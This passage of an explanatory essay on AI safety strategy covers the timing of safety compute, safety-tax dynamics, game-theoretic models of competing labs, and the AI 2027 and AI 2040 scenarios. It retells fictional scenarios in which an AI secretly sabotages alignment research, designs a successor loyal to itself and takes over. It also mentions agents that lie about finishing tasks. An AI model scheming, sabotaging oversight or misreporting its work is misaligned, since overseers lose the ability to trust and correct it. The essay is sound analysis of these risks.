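The table applies Gan's formulas to both cases. It shows how productive safety research must be at a later date, relative to the start, for an extra percentage point of safety share to be equally valuable at both times. The calculations assume that the danger follows its full-speed schedule and, where the amount of compute matters, that learning from compute grows with its square root.

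| Month | Danger still ahead | Productivity needed if only the share matters | Productivity needed if the amount matters | Productivity reached if it triples by month 18 | Productivity reached if it rises tenfold by month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 88% | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 75% | 5.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 17 | 48% | 13 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

If productivity only triples, early work is better value whether the share or the amount matters. In Gan's model, better AI models raise the productivity of capability research tenfold. If they helped safety research as much, early work would still be better value if only the share mattered, but late work would be better if the amount mattered. The argument for late spending therefore depends on AI helping safety research about as much as it helps capability research, and on safety research making good use of extra compute.

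### Where the need for safety work peaks

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) examines how much safety work each level of capability requires. The "safety tax" is how much a developer must invest in safety, relative to capabilities, to stay safe. A tax of 10% means one unit of safety work for every ten of capability work, or about 9% of the two combined.

Cotton-Barratt expects this tax to be low for the first AIs that are about as capable as people. They would struggle to build up independent power or run a leading AI laboratory in secret, and developers could watch for attempts to steer their research from within. The tax should also be fairly low for very advanced superintelligence, because earlier AIs will have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment. It probably peaks in between, with mild to moderate superintelligence, when AIs may have automated capability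 research but not yet safety research, which has fewer good measures of success. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this picture.

Even if the peak comes late, there is reason to do safety work early. *Safety tax functions*, an essay Cotton-Barratt published four days earlier, measures the total invested in safety and in capabilities up to each point, so early safety work counts towards later requirements. Suppose the required tax is 10% until a developer has invested 50 units in capabilities, then climbs to 40% by the time it has invested 100. A developer that does only the minimum at first will have invested five units in safety by the time it has invested 50 in capabilities. It must then add 35 units of safety work during the next 50 units of capability work, a rate of 70%. A developer that invests in safety at a rate of 40% from the beginning avoids this jump, which might be impossible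 in the middle of a race.

The danger may also peak after the takeoff period, which ends before superintelligence in most forecasts. More danger would then lie ahead at every date than the table shows, so a developer would have less reason to cut its safety share towards the end. In Gan's model, continuing danger makes the best schedule less front-loaded, but the schedule still puts more safety labour early unless safety research also becomes more productive.

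Cotton-Barratt does not want developers to neglect the early systems, because later work can't prevent a disaster that those systems have already caused. The early work should also include AI tools that speed up safety research or help people coordinate, because both would make the peak easier to handle. Carlsmith follows the same logic in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, where he plans to automate experiments first. Early labour of this kind makes late labour more productive, so a developer that skips it and waits for better AI researchers may find that it can't yet trust them.

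### Whether early findings last

Early work is much less attractive if its results stop applying to later systems. *Safety tax functions* distinguishes problems that people can solve once from problems that keep returning. For example, error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, and builders can use fire-resistant materials in much larger buildings than the inventors had in mind. Computer security problems keep returning because each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new ways to attack. Many problems are a mixture and require one large effort followed by a smaller, permanent one.

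Alignment research probably includes both work that goes out of date as models change and work that stays useful. A way of detecting deception that relies on one model's internal structure might fail on the next model. A reliable way of checking AI-written research might last much longer.

Gan also considers knowledge that loses half its value over the takeoff period. This weakens the case for early safety work only modestly. By the formulas behind the table, the productivity needed at month 12 falls only from 3.1 to 2.7 if the share is all that matters, because work done at month 12 also loses value before the most dangerous models arrive. Gan tests ten versions in which safety research does not also advance capabilities. Only the version that combines fading knowledge with a threefold rise in productivity could move the best schedule towards later safety work.

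Existing experiments give mixed evidence on how well findings last. The methods from Anthropic's August 2026 experiment carried over to somewhat larger models, but the best method from the April experiment did not clearly help a production model. Neither experiment covers a jump as large as the one from an Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI.

Developers could measure both disputed quantities. They could give each new model the same safety problems and the same compute to see how fast AI's usefulness for alignment grows. They could also test whether early findings last by applying old methods to each new model and recording how much of the benefit remains. The ten faults from the August experiment would be a convenient starting point, but they all have scores, and late AIs may help most with work that has none, such as designing new evaluations.

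### Slowing down late

The AI Futures Project's argument is mainly about when to slow down, which is a separate decision from when to spend labour. The group objects to holding capability research at a constant low share of compute because most of the extra time comes while AIs are still relatively weak. In Gan's equations, too, a developer that halves its research share finishes 4.1 months later, but 3.7 of those months come in the first half of the capability range. The second half, where three quarters of the danger lies, lengthens only from 2.9 to 3.3 months.

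A developer could make better use of those months by advancing at full speed and then pausing. In the companion paper on deadlines, Gan works out when to take a single 12-month pause in which safety research also gets the compute that capability research was using.

| Safety productivity by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
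|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when safety research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then the gain is about three points. The total benefit depends much more on whether early findings last than on waiting, since losing half of them reduces the benefit of the immediate pause by about 15 points.

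A pause can also come too late, because a powerful model can do harm during the pause. In Gan's baseline, a short pause that moves research compute to safety stops reducing risk after month 16.7, because too little danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. Delay late in takeoff is especially harmful if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a rule that makes developers use older models for their research would raise the risk by 16.8 points in Gan's scenario, because most of the delay it causes comes late in takeoff.

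These results depend on Gan's assumption that danger ends with the takeoff period. If danger continues, knowledge gained just before the period ends also protects against everything afterwards, and a late delay becomes more attractive. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also favours a late pause under many assumptions. He would move quickly to highly capable AI and then wait briefly before fully deploying it. But he judges timing by the interests of people alive today, who keep dying of disease and old age during any delay, so his case for early haste is not mainly about safety research. He also finds that the longest delays make sense when safety progress is fairly slow, because a short wait is enough if progress is fast and waiting achieves little if it is extremely slow.

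*AI for AI safety* describes a sweet spot before AIs can overpower people, which would put the slowdown in the middle of the period. Carlsmith doubts that this stage would last long if developers kept going, so a developer that planned to stop there would have to recognise it quickly.

A developer can spend safety compute early and still slow down late, because chip time that safety researchers don't use in month 3 is gone by month 15, when the developer may still have a lead of several months over its rivals. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses "burning a lead" to mean slowing down alone to spend more time on safety, without falling behind. He points out that time still matters even if AIs do all the alignment work. The two-stage schedule fits this plan well because it takes the early safety compute from customers and delays no model, which leaves the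 whole lead for later.

Saving the lead for later has risks. Rivals may catch up sooner by stealing or copying the developer's best models, and the AI Futures Project says that spending more time at lower capability could be better if security is weak. It also warns that a government that plans to wait for the Automated Coder may change its mind, or still be debating whether that milestone has arrived when AIs pass a more dangerous one. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly that milestone, so its preference for late time does not justify racing through the early months.

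## Why competing developers give safety too little

In the models of the best safety share and its timing, a regulator chooses how one developer divides its compute. When companies choose for themselves, they do less safety work and advance faster than they would all prefer, for two reasons. First, a catastrophe would ruin every company, so a company that makes its own AI safer also protects its rivals but pays for all of the work itself. Second, the companies are racing to be first, and one that slows down may lose customers, investors and market leadership.

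In Gan's figures for a single developer, moving one percentage point of compute from customers to safety reduced cumulative danger by 0.033 and customers' services by 1.3%. If three similar companies each create a third of the danger, a company that makes this change alone reduces the total by only 0.011, but its customers still lose the full 1.3%. If it takes the compute from capability research instead, it also falls slightly behind its competitors.

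### How extra competitors add to the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. Precautions range from 0 to 1, and the winner's level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Suppose capability also ranges from 0 to 1, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Two teams then take precautions of one half each, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the teams think a rival's success would be only half as bad as a disaster, the risk falls to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk. In the first two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if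 the teams know their own capabilities, or each other's, because a team takes fewer precautions when it knows that it is weak or that its rival is close behind.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety, and puts a larger share into speed as more companies join the race. Dividing the same total resources among more companies therefore brings AGI sooner and makes a catastrophe more likely when it arrives.

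Once the number of competing companies passes a threshold, they keep racing even though the winner can expect to lose from building AGI. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose the winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, every company loses 200 if there is one, and the winner's AI has a 40% chance of causing one. The winner then expects to lose 20. In a race between three equal companies, one that drops out expects to lose 80, because its rivals carry on, while one that stays in expects to lose 60. Each company therefore stays in, although all three would prefer that nobody built AGI.

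Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in this model. When there are few companies, they also make it safer, because each company can do more safety work as well as move faster. But when the number of companies is above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. During crunch time, every company would suddenly have far more research labour, and whether this helped safety could depend on how many serious competitors there were.

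The model also suggests why company leaders might call for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that slows everyone lets each company be more careful without falling behind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly think they can't safely slow the race by themselves, and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

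### What a month of delay costs a racing company

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts numbers on the two forces, using the same takeoff model as before but with three competing companies. Each chooses how much of its compute to give to capability research, and tries to maximise

$$U = e^{-H}\,e^{-rT}\,(B + \Pi p)$$

*H* is the cumulative danger from all three companies, so *e*<sup>−*H*</sup> is the chance that no catastrophe happens. *T* is the month in which the company finishes the takeoff period, and *r* is the discount rate, 0.25% a month. *B* is what the company will be worth even if it doesn't become the market leader. Π is the extra prize for the leader, which Gan sets at three times *B*, and *p* is the company's chance of winning it.

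Arriving early helps a company win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three companies are level.

Suppose the three companies are level, and one of them considers finishing a month later. Waiting reduces the value of its payoff by 0.25%. Its chance of winning the prize also falls from 33.3% to 31.7%, which reduces the payoff's value by another 2.5%. The delay is worthwhile only if it makes survival at least 2.75% more likely. But the company delays only its own models, which create a third of the danger. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three companies would reduce cumulative danger by at least about 0.083, or three times 2.75%.

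If a common rule sets the same research share for all three companies, they delay together. No company's chance of winning the prize changes, and the whole reduction in danger counts. To be worthwhile, a month's delay then needs to reduce cumulative danger by only 0.0025, about one thirty-third of the reduction needed without the rule.

The table shows what happens with and without each force. The 37 months in the second row come from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

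| What the companies take into account | Cut in danger that justifies a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contest, and a third of the danger they create | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest, and all the danger they create | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, and a third of the danger they create | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
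| A common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If companies still ignore two thirds of the danger they create, ending the contest lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If they already counted all of that danger, ending the contest would lower the risk only from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the same gap. The contest's share depends on which problem is fixed first, because the effects of the contest and the ignored danger multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the danger needs three times as large a reduction in danger to make up for any private loss, including a worse chance of the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains about 65% of the gap.

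These results depend on Gan's assumption that racing companies give 50% of their compute to capability research. Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore shows that impatience and shared danger are too weak to explain why companies would race this hard if the danger is as high as 75%, but it can't show that a contest is what makes real companies do so. If winning mattered less, companies would slow down a great deal. Halving the advantage of a head start would reduce the share of compute they give to capability research to 8% and the risk to 49%.

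The common rule is also more extreme than anything a government is likely to adopt. It sets the research share at 0.06%, which almost stops capability research. That share maximises the companies' joint payoff, which leaves out their customers, the rest of society and competitors abroad. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the risk would still be 47%.

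### More rivals and shorter takeoffs

With two companies instead of three, the racing share falls from 50% to 11% and the risk from 75% to 53%. With four or five companies, each gives 95% of its compute to capability research, all but the fixed 5% for safety, and the risk rises to 81%. Each extra company gives the others one more rival to take the prize from. It also reduces the part of the total danger that each company creates and therefore takes into account.

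This differs from the result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which more companies share a fixed pool of resources. Gan assumes that every new company has its own full supply of compute, but that the total danger stays the same for any given research share. If each new company added its own danger instead, companies might race less hard as more joined, but the total risk would still rise in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies.

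A short takeoff also makes companies race harder. In Gan's model, with the advantage of a head start held constant, companies give 95% of their compute to capability research when a full-speed takeoff would last 12 months or less, and 33% when it would last 36 months. In a short takeoff, the same total danger falls within fewer months, so each month of waiting exposes people to more of it. Companies therefore have less reason to slow down when safety researchers have the least time.

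Both forces would disappear if every company published its capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead, and each would take the full danger into account because its research would move all of them forward. In Gan's model, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies would probably publish late and keep some findings private, which would bring back part of the contest. Publication would also help foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

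### When only one company holds back

A company could slow down alone without waiting for a rule. If one of the three adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three.

| Research share of the company that holds back | Research share its rivals choose | Risk if one company holds back | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's benefit |
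|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the benefit comes from the company's own restraint. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. Their reaction is also hard to predict. When one company slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is more than three times what a company is worth without it, but speed up if the prize is smaller. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly three times that value, so slowing down slightly has no effect on rivals, while slowing down a lot slows them somewhat. The University of Chicago reports a more hopeful result from the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals also slow down if a company convincingly commits to doing so.

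In Gan's model, a joint promise to slow down would not hold by itself, because each company would gain by breaking it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested a contract requiring all the companies to use half their compute for safety, so that none would lose its relative position. Cotra thought this would probably run into serious antitrust problems.

### When every company has to do more safety work

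So far, each company in the race has given 5% of its compute to safety. Gan also imposes higher safety shares on all three companies and lets them choose their research shares again.

| Safety share imposed on every company | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

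The companies speed up because, with better safety research, a delay removes less danger but still lowers their chance of winning by the same amount. Under Gan's formulas, a 25% safety share would have reduced the risk to about 46% if the companies had kept their research share at 50%. Racing harder raises the risk to 53.6%, which undoes about a quarter of the improvement. Companies also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancelled 26% to 34% of the benefit in the cases Gan tried. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would leave the same incentive in place because it sets no limit on speed.

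The model probably exaggerates this reaction. Companies in the model spend 25% of their compute on safety and 75% on capability research, which leaves none for serving customers. They accept this because the payoff formula includes no revenue during takeoff. A real company needs that revenue to pay for its chips, so it could not speed up as much.

More importantly, this model holds safety effort fixed, so it can explain how fast companies advance but not why they choose a low safety share. If companies could choose their safety share, they would raise it, because in the model they lose nothing by taking compute from customers. They might even take compute from capability research. Suppose one company moves 5% of its compute from capability research to safety, doubling its safety share. By Gan's formulas, it finishes about 0.6 months later, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3%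 to 32.3%. Together, the delay and the lower chance of winning reduce its expected payoff by about 1.6%. But the chance that everyone survives rises from 25% to at least 28%, which is worth much more to the company than what it loses.

If the danger at full speed were 10% instead of 75%, the same move would make survival only about 1% more likely, and the company would lose from it. The company breaks even when the danger is roughly 16%. A company might therefore keep its safety share low because it thinks the danger is modest, because it doubts that more compute would produce much more safety knowledge, or because it needs the revenue. In this model, competition alone doesn't explain a low share if the company believes the danger is very high. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain the safety share more directly, because in their model companies choose between safety and speed.

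### When companies would slow down by themselves

In the models so far, each company settles on one course for the whole race, but real companies can watch their rivals and change speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can race, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety advances at a constant rate whatever the companies do, and more slowly than a company's top speed. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, can happen only when the leading company's models are more capable than current safety measures can handle, and the risk usually grows as that gap widens.

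Whether competing companies slow down depends on how the danger compares with the profits they would give up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company's progress at top speed makes its own profits grow at a rate of 2 and reduces its rival's at a rate of 1. Suppose safety advances at half that speed. If both companies slow to match it, each gives up growth at a rate of 0.5, whereas a company that slows alone gives up growth at a rate of 1.

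- If the danger from racing is equivalent to a constant rate below 0.5, the companies can't sustain a slower pace, because each gains by racing whatever the other does.
- If the rate is between 0.5 and 1, both outcomes can last. Each company is willing to match the pace of safety if the other does, and each races if the other races.
- If the rate is above 1, racing all the time is no longer stable, because a company would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did.

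In the middle range, companies need confidence in each other more than they need punishment. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* makes a similar point with a simpler game in which two sides either build superintelligence or don't. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building whatever the other does. But if the other side holds back, building alone pays only when the likely gain from winning exceeds the likely loss from a catastrophe. With *W* as the value of winning and *D* as the size of the loss, mutual restraint is stable when the probability of catastrophe is above

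$$\frac{W}{W + D}$$

The threshold for holding back is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it is only equally bad. Companies may need a higher probability than governments do before they hold back, because a company that cares only about profit can lose no more than its future profits, whereas a government should also count its citizens' lives. Fudenberg and Koh likewise note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took wider losses into account.

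Even when companies can sustain a slower pace, they may start too late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading company whose AI is slightly too capable for current safety measures pauses until safety catches up, but one that has gone much too far keeps racing, because the wait would be so long, with dangerous systems already in existence, that pausing no longer seems worth the lost profits. Faster safety progress makes a slower pace easier to sustain, partly because companies don't have to slow down as much to match it.

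Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company can improve its internal models for months before rivals see them in a product. If that lag is six months and safety advances at half of top speed, a company that secretly returns to top speed gains three months' worth of full-speed progress before anyone notices. In the middle range of danger, companies can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as those from METR, could shorten it. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies companies that can stop only once and permanently. When the danger is high, each wants to stop only if its rival does, and if they can't observe each other well, each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

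These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but in their model teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to one another. Knowing that a rival is close then only gives a team a reason to take more risk. When companies can react, the same knowledge also lets them reward restraint and respond to cheating. Frontier developers release AI systems every few months and react to each other's releases, so the model with repeated choices seems closer to their situation.

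### How people and companies behave under pressure

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

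The experiment did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

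These findings fit the idea that people respond to the contest more than to the level of danger. But they come from an exploratory analysis, so another experiment should test them. Each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to shared danger.

How companies assign their researchers now is a more direct reason to doubt that they will redirect their AI labour to alignment. They employ many people who could work on alignment, but they assign most of their researchers to capabilities. If a company should assign most of its human-level AIs to alignment, it is hard to see why it shouldn't do the same with its human researchers now. If the reason is that it has to keep up with its rivals, that will still be true when the first company builds human-level AI, because the second will probably be only a few months behind.

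A company could reply that it makes sense to change priorities when AIs reach human level, because they will be close to dangerous then, whereas today's models are not very dangerous. This is consistent, but it requires companies to resist competition when they have the most to lose by doing so. Their record so far is not encouraging. OpenAI disbanded the team it had pledged a fifth of its compute. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training or delay new models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that stopping would help nobody if rivals carried on.

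By contrast, Anthropic's figures for one week of July 2026 show that it used AI more heavily for safety than for other research, though safety still received only 12% of that AI labour.

### Reasons the pressure may be weaker

A company that fixes faults its customers notice, such as agents that delete files or lie about finishing a task, gains an advantage over its competitors. Visible accidents can also change a company's behaviour quickly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led OpenAI to pause its own model training. Altman later said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. But this pressure works only on faults that people notice, and customers would still buy a scheming model that behaved well until it could take over.

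Safety work may also slow a company only slightly in the race. In the calculation above, a company that doubled its safety share by cutting capability research delayed its finish by less than three weeks. Anthropic's point that safety research uses relatively little compute supports this, at least until copies of an AI researcher replace human safety researchers. If safety needs half of the compute, the delay would be much longer.

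A company that is ahead can use part of its lead to be careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, leaders take more precautions as their lead grows, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model they sometimes pause for safety. The race experiment also gives some support to the idea that people take fewer risks when they are ahead. But Cotra expects the leading companies to be within about a month of one another when crunch time begins. In Gan's model, a one-month lead over two level rivals raises a company's chance of the prize only from 33% to 35%, and a month is little time for safety research. If one company later pulls far ahead, it will have more time for that research.

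Competition can also lead companies to delay deployment so that they can learn from what happens to their rivals' systems, according to Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026). They find premature deployment more likely when the companies' technologies are similar. The leading developers all build large language models with broadly similar methods, so the possibility of delay may offer little reassurance. Waiting also works only if the rival's failure leaves everyone else unharmed.

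The contest accounts for less of the risk when the danger is lower. When Gan repeats the analysis with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share without the contest | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Part of the gap closed by ending the contest first | 91% | 69% |
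| Part of the gap closed by ending the contest second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

In the 25% case, shared danger therefore explains more of the gap, on average, than the contest does. When the danger is below about 12%, companies would give at least half of their compute to capability research even if arriving first brought no advantage, because each would count only a third of a fairly small danger. Merging competitors or weakening the prize would do little to slow them in that range. Making each company pay for the danger it creates for others would address the larger part of the problem.

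## How published scenarios divide the labour

Some forecasters have written month-by-month or year-by-year scenarios of how the last stage before highly capable AI might go. They have to decide how many people and AIs work on safety, who can change that number and whether it is enough. Scenarios can also include things the formal models leave out, such as AIs that sabotage the research and managers who ignore warnings.

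### The split in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's Agent-3 fully automates coding in March 2027, and by September its successor, Agent-4, is better than any human at AI research. Safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. In October, a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario splits into two endings.

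The compute figures come from a supplement, *Compute Forecast*, in which Dean (2025) estimates what share of a leading company's "internal workloads" goes to alignment. These workloads include generating training data, running experiments and running AI researchers, but not training runs. The last two columns below follow from Dean's other figures, with compute measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

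| Period | Internal workloads as a share of all compute | Alignment's share of internal workloads | Alignment's share of all compute | Chips for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25% | 5% | 1.3% | 3,000 |
| 2025 | 28% | 4% | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| 2026 | 30% | 3% | 0.9% | 36,000 |
| Early 2027 | 47% | 3% | 1.4% | 99,000 |
| Late 2027, if racing | 63% | 3% | 1.9% | 280,000 |

Alignment's share of internal work falls, but its share of all compute rises in 2027 because the company moves chips from serving customers and training models to internal research. By late 2027, alignment has about 90 times as much compute as in 2024, while internal capability work has about 150 times as much.

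Anthropic's estimate for one week of July 2026 was higher, at 6% of research and development compute. Alignment's share in Dean's forecast for 2026 is only about 1.3% if training runs count as research. Part of the difference may come from how broadly Anthropic and Dean define safety work, since including monitoring would raise Dean's figure to about 4%.

Dean expects the company to run 300,000 AI researcher copies in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of the year. In the main scenario, the company has 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times. The AI Futures Project doesn't say how many work on safety, and refers only to "an army of Agent-3 copies". If alignment received 3% of this labour, the same as its share of internal compute, it would have the equivalent of 45,000 of the best coders working at normal speed.

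The scenario is more specific about people. Of the 200 OpenBrain staff who know about its best models, 140 work on capabilities and 10 on alignment. Another 25 work on security, monitoring and control, and 15 on teams that prepare for dangerous capabilities. Alignment therefore has 5% of these staff, or 25% if the last two groups are counted with it as safety staff. If 3% of the AI labour went to alignment, each of the ten alignment researchers would have to keep up with AI output equal to that of about 4,500 top coders.

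### Why alignment fails in one ending and succeeds in the other

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem.

Agent-3's copies can code safety experiments quickly, but people still have to judge the results, because they can't trust Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that only looks good. Agent-3 is also worse at alignment research than at capability research, so the speedup ratio defined earlier is below 1. OpenBrain trained it on a lot of capability research and hardly any alignment research, which is also harder to train for.

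Agent-4 is very good at alignment research but uses that skill for its own purposes. It deliberately does poor work on the small part of the research that could solve the problem or expose it. It then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. It does most of this openly, because aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 takes much the same research as aligning it to the company's rules.

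AI 2027 has Agent-4 concentrate on interpretability, partly because the AI Futures Project expects cheap, plentiful labour to help most in fields that need little compute. Some people expect AI to help safety more than capabilities for the same reason. But in the scenario, once Agent-4 understands its own workings, it can also build a far more capable successor. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone.

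By September, giving safety research a larger share of the AI labour would have achieved little in this ending. More copies of Agent-3 would have given the same ten people more results to judge, and more copies of Agent-4 would have worked against OpenBrain. A larger share in the spring might have helped more, for instance by making Agent-3 better at alignment research before OpenBrain depended on it.

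In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its research and catch them contradicting one another. The company then has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

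The enlarged team explores dozens of approaches and puts the most resources into making AIs reason in plain English, without training the reasoning to look good. The first result, Safer-1, speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can read what it is planning. Hundreds more alignment researchers join over the following weeks. They try different ways of training the model and read its reasoning to see which give it the intended goals. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, an aligned model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-2 helps people oversee Safer-3, a more capable model whose reasoning people can't follow on their own. Safer-3 then designs a superintelligence, Safer-4.

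AIs do most of the intellectual work and all of the coding. The AI Futures Project thinks hundreds of top human researchers would have needed many years to do the same work without the AIs. Even so, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending.

Even this delay is enough for OpenBrain to lose its two-month lead over DeepCent. It recovers because the President uses emergency powers to shut down the leading AI projects of five American competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain could therefore devote 60% of its enlarged supply to safety without taking any compute from its existing work. The scenario doesn't give the actual share. Dean's supplement says only that it "spikes" in this ending, in a footnote that appears to be about alignment's share.

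The two endings differ in too many other ways to show how much a larger safety share is worth. The slowdown ending also has more people to judge the research, an AI whose reasoning they can read, and far more compute. That ending isn't clearly safe either. By April 2028 the researchers can't keep up, and AIs have written most of the tests and arguments meant to show that Safer-4 is aligned. A small committee also controls the superintelligence.

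### A decade of delay in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project preferred slowing down to racing but did not recommend either ending as a plan. It published its recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, lists the plan's four principles:

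- The agreement bans very fast progress driven by automated AI research.
- Data centres that train frontier models publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while those that serve customers stay private.
- Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so no single project gets far ahead.
- Each side can destroy the computing power the other has added since the agreement if it breaks down.

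These rules would change who does safety research. OpenBrain had ten alignment researchers in its inner circle and brought in outsiders only in an emergency. Under *Plan A*, researchers anywhere could study frontier developers' methods and look for faults in them. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes more openness from AI companies as one of the plan's main demands.

According to 80,000 Hours, the extra decade under the agreement would go towards solving alignment, spreading the power that AI brings and keeping the process reversible. AI would still transform society during that time, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

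One of the *AI 2040* authors told a reader on the Alignment Forum that the scenario's delay would give people many years with AIs of roughly human level, and that many people would have access to them. This resembles Carlsmith's proposal to hold capability back in the sweet spot. The author hoped that people would use this time to make progress on getting AIs to reason well about philosophy, but he agreed that this might be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The team's fullest discussion of the problem, in a supplement on alignment research, assumes a different plan with much less time.

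A long delay makes the safety share less important, since 0.8% of AI research labour over ten years can match the 5% over 18 months in the earlier worked example. Steps that can't be hurried would also fit much more easily into ten years.

The split also depends on how the agreement slows progress. Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the plan lets the supply of compute grow while holding back better algorithms. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that Tom Davidson calls the extra compute "dry tinder". The agreement would keep these chips out of the most dangerous capability research, but companies could quickly move them there if the agreement collapsed. If capability research had been using a tenth of all compute, it could get ten times as many chips almost at once. It would then go about three times as fast, assuming the rate of progress grows with the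 square root of compute.

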